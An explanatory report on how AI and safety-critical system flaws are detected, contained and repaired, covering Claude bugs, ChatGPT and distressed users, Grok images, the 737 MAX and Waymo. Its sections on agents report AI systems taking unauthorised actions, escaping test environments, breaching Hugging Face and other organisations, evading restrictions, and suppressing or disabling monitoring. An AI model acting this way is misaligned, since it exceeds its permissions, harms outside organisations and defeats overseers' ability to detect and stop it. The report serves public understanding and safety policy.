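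The symptoms also varied between services and between users. In 2024 Clinton had described a service in which every server runs the same software around the same weights. By the summer of 2025 Anthropic was running Claude on three kinds of chip and offering it through Amazon and Google as well as directly, and copies with identical weights did not all behave alike. The routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, where a tester would almost never have seen it. Anthropic's own service tended to send a user's follow-up questions to the same server as the first. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, a programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some of them got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, so their reports contradicted each other.

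The problem of lost words dated back to at least December 2024. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one) and then draws one. That month Anthropic found that its software for Google's chips sometimes dropped the most probable token when the model was set to always choose it, and engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to two parts of the calculation that used different levels of numerical precision. They rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only in certain configurations, and the same question could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact method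 that was slightly less efficient.

Even the end of the episode is hard to date. Anthropic announced on 9 September, in its public incident log *Model output quality* (2025), that it had resolved two faults. Three days later it added that the second had also affected Opus 3. According to the postmortem, the fix for the routing error did not reach all of Anthropic's own service until 16 September, or Amazon's until 18 September. Customers who relied on the first notice would have stopped looking for the problem too early.

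### Users in mental distress

Harm to people in mental distress took far longer to recognise. On 2 May 2025, while explaining the sycophancy episode, OpenAI acknowledged that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work. In late September it began testing a system that moves sensitive conversations to a model meant to handle them with more care, according to a statement by Nick Turley, its head of ChatGPT (reproduced in Willison, 2025). On 27 October, almost six months after the acknowledgement, it published estimates of how many people might be at risk.

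OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. heise online's *ChatGPT* assumed 800 million weekly users, which would mean about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. These figures cover distress from any cause, so they don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed.

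OpenAI also claimed that an update to GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model, had led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. It offered three kinds of evidence, which do not use the same baseline.

| Type of conversation | Fall in poor responses in actual use, compared with GPT-5 of 15 August | Fall in poor responses as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test score, previous and new GPT-5 |
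|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

heise online questioned why the comparison model kept changing. The clinicians' ratings are the most reassuring part, since doctors and psychologists judged the answers themselves, and they show a smaller improvement than the headline figure. They also came from deliberately difficult conversations, so the two sets of percentages can both be right. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable. Nobody can count failures precisely when experts disagree about one case in four. Even if the 65% figure is correct, 35 of every 100 earlier failures would still occur.

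Automatic detection is also difficult because the cases are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages, or one in 10,000, contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 99% of those messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million messages, it would find 99 of the 100 real cases and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real cases. The signals can also be spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversations, as OpenAI wrote in May 2026.

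Before October 2025, OpenAI's standard safety tests for new models covered suicide and self-harm, but not emotional reliance or other mental health emergencies. Users were unlikely to catch what the tests missed. Someone who believes a chatbot has confirmed a conspiracy against him thinks it is working well. His relatives may see him deteriorate without knowing what he tells the chatbot. People also fall ill in this way without chatbots, so one more case looks like ordinary misfortune, as one more heart attack did when Vioxx was on the market.

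Lawsuits have brought many of the individual cases to light. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, used his chat logs in their 2025 lawsuit. Kristie Carrier sued on 11 June 2026 over the death of her daughter Alice in July 2025. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports her claim that Alice had expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times since January 2024 and that OpenAI's safety systems never intervened. If she is right, the first warning came 29 months before the suit, and the trouble lasted far longer than the few days of the flattering update. Courts hear mostly about grave losses that somebody has connected with the chatbot, so a person who gradually gives up friends for it is much less likely to appear in their records.

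The litigation has grown quickly. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the motion behind that order, which covered eight cases, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. By June IBTimes UK counted at least 18 related suits, and Florida had become the first state to sue. PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues* reports that eight states later brought coordinated suits over safeguards for vulnerable users. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits on 16 October.

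The lawsuits do not prove that ChatGPT caused these deaths. In the Raine case, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed the boy's misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Basic legal questions also remain open, such as whether a chatbot is a product or a service. A federal judge let one family's suit go ahead in April 2026, but he decided only that it could run alongside a similar case in a state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* that, in separate cases over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI argued in November that courts should not hold it to a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a credible threat. The outcome of those cases could affect what a developer must do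 after noticing danger in a single conversation.

Some of the alleged failures came after the October 2025 improvements. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died on 22 April 2026, allege that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before his death and that nobody alerted them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). One case cannot test a claimed reduction of 65%, but it does illustrate how a developer can know about a type of failure, measure it and still miss an instance.

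### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026 a different kind of flaw came to light. AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had reached outside systems without permission while developers were training or testing them. An outside organisation may notice this kind of flaw before the developer does.

That happened with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its investigators recovered records of agents' activity from 9 to 13 July 2026, and it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. That was eleven days after the first recorded activity and four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.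 OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

Anthropic took longer to disclose its own cases. On 30 July it revealed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). About three months or more passed between the earliest event and the disclosure, including both the time Anthropic took to notice and the time it took to tell the public. OpenAI also faces an allegation that its models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, made in the lawsuit Bonta filed on 16 November and reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

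Detection can also be fast. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI detected an agent's escape from its test environment within minutes on 20 September. The training run still continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in, according to IBTimes UK.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI had told his investigators of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly reported only 27 by the time he sued. The larger number covers losses of control during testing, not 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that every major AI laboratory has faced the same challenge and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* and Boone.

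Unlike a biased risk score, an AI agent can interfere with the monitoring meant to catch its errors. In October 2026, according to Boone, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The simple model of detection treats the chance that a failure leads to a recognised report as fixed. If the faulty system can lower that chance, a month without reports is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

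### What reporting duties can shorten

Governments have begun to require developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, requires the makers of the most advanced models to report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers risk fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. The statute gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours.

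Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within ten days if somebody has died. This requirement will take effect when the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply. Article 55 requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

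These deadlines start when the developer learns of a problem, so they can shorten the time between discovery and disclosure but do not directly shorten the detection lag. If a 15-day rule had covered Claude's routing error, Anthropic could have complied fully and still not opened an investigation until late August. Such a deadline also gives a careless developer a reason not to search thoroughly for problems, although SB 53 does protect whistleblowing employees.

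The thresholds also exclude a lot. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California's authorities concluded that the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the statute, losing control of a model is a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and this hack caused neither. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. The European definition of a serious incident is wider and includes serious harm to one person's health and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination in hiring could qualify. But the duty in Article 73 applies only if the provider sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the harm, and that link is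 hard to establish for users in distress.

Faster disclosure still helps, because other developers may have the same fault. If Anthropic knew about its earliest breaches in the spring, a prompt report could have led OpenAI to check its own test environments before July. Pooling every developer's reports in a public office would also speed up detection, as in the earlier example of 10,000 employers. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and notes that New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks.

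A duty to look for flaws would shorten the detection lag more than a duty to report them. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, as reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). According to Diario TI, the proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to bypass other organisations' security controls and expose confidential information. Such monitoring might have alerted OpenAI to the events of July sooner. It would not help a job applicant rejected by a biased model, because the rejection would not look like a security breach.

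## Stopping the harm while a repair is prepared

Before releasing a repair, a developer can take interim measures that limit the harm without removing the flaw. OpenAI did this when it quickly changed GPT-4o's system prompt before the slower rollback.

### Six interim measures

The table runs roughly from the quickest and cheapest measure to the most costly. The times are rough guides.

| Measure | What it stops | What it costs users | When it is unavailable or fails |
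|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt (hours) | Behaviour that a plain instruction can discourage | Usually little, though new wording can alter unrelated answers | The model ignores the instruction, or customers write their own system prompts |
| Add a filter (hours to weeks) | Requests or answers that software can recognise as harmful | Refusals of harmless requests | No single answer looks wrong, as with a slight bias in ranking applicants |
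| Roll back (about a day) | Flaws that a recent update introduced | Improvements made since the earlier version | No earlier version is safe, or the flaw is as old as the model |
| Switch off a feature (hours) | Harm that depends on that feature | The feature's harmless uses as well | The flaw affects everything the model does |
| Withdraw the model (hours to days) | New harm from every copy the developer controls | The whole service | Users have no safe substitute, or customers hold their own copies |
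| Pause training or internal use (hours to begin, often weeks in length) | Harm during development, and the release of further flawed models | Later improvements | The harm comes from copies already in public use |

A filter that prevents failures can also block many harmless requests. In the earlier case of a model that makes a billion decisions a day and fails in one in a million, a filter that catches 80% of the failures and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else would prevent 800 failures a day. It would also block about ten million harmless requests a day, or 12,500 for every failure prevented. A developer might accept that if the failures could kill people and the blocked users could easily get help elsewhere, but it would be absurd to accept it for a flaw that makes answers rude.

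A rollback requires a good earlier version. OpenAI had one in April 2025. The maker of the health-care risk score could not have removed its bias by rolling back, because the score was designed to predict cost.

When a model is withdrawn, somebody else has to make its decisions. If an employer suspends a biased hiring model, those decisions go back to hiring managers, who have the bias that the field experiments measured. Black applicants gain from the withdrawal only if the model treated them worse than the managers do.

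A partial measure applied quickly can prevent more failures than a complete one applied late. Suppose a flaw causes 1,000 failures a day and the repair will take 30 days. If the developer does nothing, there will be 30,000 failures. A filter that starts after one day and catches 80% reduces the total to 6,800, with 1,000 on the first day and 200 on each of the other 29. Withdrawing the model instead leads to fewer failures only if the developer does it within the first 6.8 days. If the developer adds the filter after one day and withdraws the model after three, there are 1,400 failures, so a crude filter is useful even while managers are still deciding whether to withdraw the model.

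### Grok's image editing

On 29 December 2025 the social network X began letting users alter real photographs with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People used it to make sexualised images of women and children. Grok posted the results in public, so the problem was visible without an audit. Requests peaked at 199,612 on 2 January, according to an analysis by the firm Peryton Intelligence quoted in Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*.

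X and xAI could have switched the feature off for everyone that day, but they restricted it in stages. X limited it to paying users on 9 January and added technical barriers against undressing people on 14 January, according to a report from The Independent carried by Newswav. The companies also blocked the feature in places where it was illegal, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. The separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people after 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

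The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated how many such images Grok had made by 9 January. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images and sorted them with the help of AI. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) were sexualised, which scales up to about 3.0 million, or 190 a minute. About 0.5% of the sample appeared to show children, which scales up to an estimated 23,000 images.

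With a sample of that size, chance could move the total by only about 30,000 either way. The figure for children is based on roughly 100 images, so chance alone could put it anywhere from about 18,000 to 28,000. The definition of "sexualised" and the AI's accuracy in sorting the images are larger sources of uncertainty. CCDH also did not assess whether the people shown had consented, so 3.0 million is not a count of people wronged.

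A separate estimate in The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) supports CCDH's estimate of the scale. The newspaper counted 4.4 million images in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. CCDH put the number of such images at almost two million over 11 days, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

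Almost all of these images came before the first restriction. In the earlier model of detection, most of the harm built up while the developer waited for enough reports. Here the alarm came almost at once, and the harm built up while the companies decided what to do. At CCDH's average of about 273,000 sexualised images a day, an effective block on 2 January instead of 9 January would have prevented roughly 1.9 million. Central control made such a block possible from the first day but, as with the manufacturer of Vioxx, did not make the companies use it.

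### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

Boeing 737 MAX aircraft shared a flaw, as copies of an AI model do. Each carried MCAS, flight-control software that could push the nose down without the pilots' command, and a faulty sensor could make it do so repeatedly. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018. On 7 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a directive on how crews should respond, and Boeing began reworking the software while the planes kept flying.

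The FAA finished a risk analysis on 3 December 2018, FlightGlobal reports. The agency projected that, without a fix, the flaw would cause 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, according to The Columbian. It grounded the aircraft only after an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, 97 days after the analysis. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The projection of 15.4 crashes covered a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for decades. It assumed that 99 crews out of 100 would react correctly within ten seconds, amid what Peter DeFazio, chairman of the House Transportation Committee, called a "cacophony" of alarms, in remarks reported by the aviation news service AIN (2019). If the projected number of crashes rises in proportion to the share of crews who fail, a success rate of 90 in 100 would have meant 154 crashes. An official who trusted the lower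 figure might have thought that a repair within months would come soon enough, because 15.4 crashes over 30 years is about one every two years, and airlines had received only a small part of the fleet by early 2019.

DeFazio accused the FAA of having "rolled the dice" with passengers' lives. A later independent report criticised the agency's method for using subjective judgements where it lacked data, according to The Columbian. One crash cannot prove a probability wrong, but during the interim period the agency had relied on a guess about how people would behave under stress.

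AI developers make a similar guess when they leave a flawed model running and tell users to check its answers. The doctors who reviewed the health-care score's recommendations barely corrected its bias, even though they had much longer than ten seconds. Companies are also slow to suspend a service while they repair it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, refused to do so near schools.

### A model that OpenAI paused and restored

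Interim measures work best when few people are using the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the most favourable example. OpenAI had built a model to work by itself for hours or days and made it available, under monitoring, to a limited number of its own staff. The model took unauthorised actions and found ways round restrictions that had usually stopped earlier models. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed the problem.

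OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures it had observed into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, because forgetting them had been one cause of the failures. Its old controls checked each action separately, so a series of acceptable steps could add up to something no supervisor would have approved. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that tracks the whole task and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. OpenAI also gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

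Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" unwanted actions and that those they missed were of low severity. OpenAI then resumed limited use and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks. Staff could not use the model during the pause, and the first version of the monitor, which was cautious by design, sometimes interrupted legitimate work.

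This is how the optimistic reply is supposed to work, with a small trial that contains the harm while engineers repair the flaw. But the evidence comes from OpenAI, which chose the situations to replay, judged which misses were minor, and gave no rate for either the failures or the catches. Success in situations that have already caused trouble is also weak evidence of success in new ones. On the day it published the account, OpenAI discovered that its agents had probably carried out the intrusion at Hugging Face.

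The trial did not contain everything either. In one case the model published its work on a public site despite instructions to report only inside the company. OpenAI took the contribution down quickly, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same programming contest cited it. The effect was harmless, perhaps useful, but something dangerous would have been no easier to recall.

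### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both went further after the summer's intrusions and paused some of the work that produces new models. In August OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might be dangerously capable at hacking. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety and delayed its largest planned run of the same type of training.

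A wider pause followed the escape of 20 September, which OpenAI detected within minutes but took hours to stop. The automatic shutdown failed, so somebody had to end the run by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Fast detection helped very little because OpenAI had not made sure that its means of stopping the model worked.

OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would not resume training the model involved and would start a new run with better safeguards. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, and announced this on 23 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

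During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and wrongly configured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said it had fixed these weaknesses and had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found other weaknesses, one of which could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

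During its summer pause, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to its previous work.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would be longer if safety work had not progressed enough by January (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei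 Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also held back the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build later ones.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when the delay ends. It adds that the company had told investors in October of a delay of more than a month, and that it released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. The post accepts that there was some delay, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a related criticism of the summer pauses, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable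 pacing" and that companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls.

These pauses are some evidence against the fear that competition will stop a company from ever slowing down. But they were short, and each company decided for itself when it had done enough. They also addressed a narrow kind of harm. Stopping a training run can prevent an agent from breaking out of it, but it doesn't change the answers last year's model gives to a person in distress.

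### When the first failure cannot be undone

Everything described so far assumes that somebody will be able to try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) examines what happens when nobody can. Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and change it until it works. Wentworth expects humanity to survive if this process works for advanced AI, and concludes that people who want to prevent a catastrophe should focus on how the process could fail.

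Wentworth's essay mentions a sudden jump in AI capabilities, after which the first system to make the jump has to be right the first time, and an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its makers. Most of the essay is about more ordinary breakdowns. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The programmers remove the messages, and the errors continue unseen. He argues that training a model on human ratings has the same effect, because it rewards the model for mistakes the raters overlook.

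GPT-4o's flattery partly fits the argument. Users' ratings helped to cause the flattery and to hide it before release, but they did not hide it for long afterwards. Leaded petrol is a harder example for an optimist, because being able to switch off a product quickly doesn't help until people know that they should. Engines ran more smoothly on leaded petrol, and no laboratory test of an engine would have shown what lead did to people over decades.

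Yudkowsky and Soares make the strictest form of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They accept that engineers can learn from AI systems too weak to overpower humanity. But they argue that the resulting methods must work on the first attempt when applied to a system that is strong enough, under conditions no earlier test could fully reproduce, because no one would survive a failure to install an update.

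The reply is that developers can still learn before the first critical attempt, even if that attempt has to succeed. They can learn from a staged rollout and from near misses, which show where the controls are weak while the damage is still small. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a direct response to Wentworth, considers whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that is more or less under control and work carefully towards one that fully accepts correction. It still concludes that trying to build a superintelligence of that kind would be reckless and likely to fail.

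Much of the disagreement is about whether the failures of today's systems resemble those of stronger ones, and whether developers use the warnings to remove causes or only to suppress symptoms. The events of 2026 partly support each side. Agents that escaped their restrictions did limited damage, and their escapes led to real changes in security. Yet OpenAI had already seen one model evade its restrictions, and had rebuilt that model's safeguards, some weeks before other agents broke into Hugging Face. Another escape followed in September. The Lion Air crash was a far more terrible warning, and Boeing and the FAA misjudged it.

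Limited release protects best against failures that appear early, are easy to see, and do little damage the first time. These include many unauthorised actions by agents and much bad advice. It protects much less against harms that take years to show or that appear only when a model has millions of users. It helps against an AI that could disable its overseers only if weaker systems show warning signs that still apply to the stronger one.

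Most of the moral failures in question are not catastrophic for society, but some are just as irreversible for the people they affect. A better model cannot bring back someone who has died, and an image may keep circulating after the software that made it has changed. The repair mostly benefits future users, which does not make up for the harm to people already affected.

Compensation is separate work, because someone has to identify the victims, tell them, and then remove the images, reconsider the rejected applications or pay damages. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It had taken 84 days to notify the Australian agency whose Medicare statistics portal the agents had entered, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. The agency could at least learn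 what had happened from OpenAI's records of the agents' activity. But an applicant whom a biased model rejected last year can be reconsidered only if the employer kept the file and someone thinks to reopen it.

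## Making the repair and checking that it worked

Developers can change a model's behaviour at several points between its training data and its answers. The point they choose largely determines whether they fix the cause of a flaw or only the reported cases.

### Where a developer can intervene

Suppose an employer's screening model marks down applicants who have taken time out of work, and all the complaints come from women who wrote "maternity leave" on their résumés.

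The quickest repair is to add a line to the system prompt telling the model to disregard maternity leave. This doesn't change the weights, so the model may still mark down someone who wrote "career break" or "caring for my father". A broader instruction covers more of these cases, provided the model follows it every time. A filter would do little against this kind of bias.

To fine-tune a model, engineers collect inputs on which it failed, pair each with the answer it should have given, and adjust the weights in small steps until those answers become more probable. The effect on other inputs depends on the examples. A thousand résumés that all mention maternity leave may teach the model only about that phrase. Résumés with gaps for illness, redundancy and military service give it a better chance of learning to ignore gaps in general. Engineers can't tell what the model has learned by looking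 at the weights, so they have to test it on kinds of gap that weren't in the examples.

Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores instead of corrected answers. The model produces many answers, a program or a second model scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward caused a flaw, changing the reward removes the cause. For example, an extra reward for thumbs-up ratings was part of the cause when GPT-4o began flattering people. But training favours any answer that scores well, including answers the engineers never wanted. If the new reward only penalises low marks for applicants with gaps, the model can avoid the penalty by giving all of them the same middling mark, regardless of merit.

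Full retraining is the most extensive repair. The developer trains a new model on different data, perhaps leaving out old hiring records in which employers rejected such applicants. This is slow and expensive, and nobody yet knows the new model's other flaws. The bias may also remain if the engineers guessed wrong about which data caused it.

An easy repair to the cause of an error can therefore work better than a laborious repair elsewhere. Changing the health-care score's target worked so well because the target was causing the errors. With a language model, engineers usually know which answers were bad but have to guess which part of the training produced them.

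### Why Waymo's cars drove past school buses

Waymo's repair of its driverless taxis is one of the few central fixes with enough public evidence for outsiders to judge whether it worked. All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove on while the arm was still out. The rule is clear and a camera can show whether a car broke it, so this flaw should have been easier to repair than unfair treatment or harmful advice.

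Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The software had long included a feature to stop the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. According to Waymo, the feature did not cause this behaviour until a release dated 20 August 2025, which the company installed widely in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, it sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way, and the car moved off.

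The first case that Waymo later traced to the fault happened on 22 September, when one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Waymo found this case through its own monitoring. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on the same date, in which a car drove around the front of a bus near children who were getting off. A media report of that incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October.

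In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such incidents and identified the fault. On 30 October the company decided not to wait for its next scheduled release, and between 5 and 17 November it updated all 3,067 affected cars in stages. The new software gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over moving out of another vehicle's way, so a car was meant to wait even if it wrongly calculated that it was blocking the bus.

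The last car received the update 56 days after the first known case. By the time Waymo filed a formal recall on 10 December, it had already updated every car, and it had no owners to notify because it owned the whole fleet. These conditions were close to ideal for distributing a repair.

### Violations after the update

In December, Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed. It had cameras on all 519 of its buses and had already complained of five violations since 5 November, when Waymo wrote that the updates were in place, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

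Those five violations are weaker evidence against the update than they first appear, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* describes the district's videos, which show 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November. The five probably fell within that period, so some or all of the cars involved may still have been running the old software. Waymo seems to have announced the fix too early, but that does not mean the fix does not work.

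Later violations are harder to explain away. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Austin had issued its 20th citation by 1 December. That month the school district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, told School Transportation News. By mid-January the total was 24.

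The violations may have become less frequent, but we can't tell from these numbers. Austin recorded about 1.5 a week before 14 November and five in the next two months. If holidays closed the schools for three of those weeks, the later rate was a little under one a week. A drop at least that large would happen by chance more than one time in five, even if the update had done nothing.

Going by its own figures, Waymo seems to have repaired only part of the problem. It linked 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by that day, so at least seven had another cause or Waymo had not yet linked them to the fault. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), Atlanta's six cases began in May, which was three months before the release that Waymo blamed. Hafezizadeh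 also said that some cars had not stopped before approaching the bus, which does not sound like a car that waits and then moves off to clear the way.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026, Education Week (2026) reports. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the NTSB's preliminary account of one incident, describes a failure that the November update could not have prevented. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Several human drivers went past. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus with its stop arms still out, as did a human driver behind the car.

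The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes further than the NTSB has, since the agency is still investigating the cause of this and the other Austin incidents. But the cars' behaviour clearly depended on people as well as software. Replacing the software in every car does not correct a remote assistant's mistake, although Waymo could centrally change the question sent to assistants, their training, or what a car does with their answer. The same article reports that Waymo was planning more tests with the district to study the buses' lighting patterns, which suggests that the company was looking for more causes.

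### The regulator's second inquiry and Waymo's reply

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported finishing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency is investigating whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it has not found that the repair failed.

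NHTSA marked the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing. If the agency counted all 25 violations that Austin and Atlanta recorded before the update was complete, "most" means at least 26 came afterwards. Austin had reported only five of these by mid-January, so the rest would have to come from later months or other places. NHTSA may instead have counted fewer of the early cases.

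That most incidents came after the update does not mean that the cars got worse, because almost a year passed between the update and the new inquiry, compared with three months between the August release and the update. The weekly rate could have fallen by well over half and most incidents would still have come after the update.

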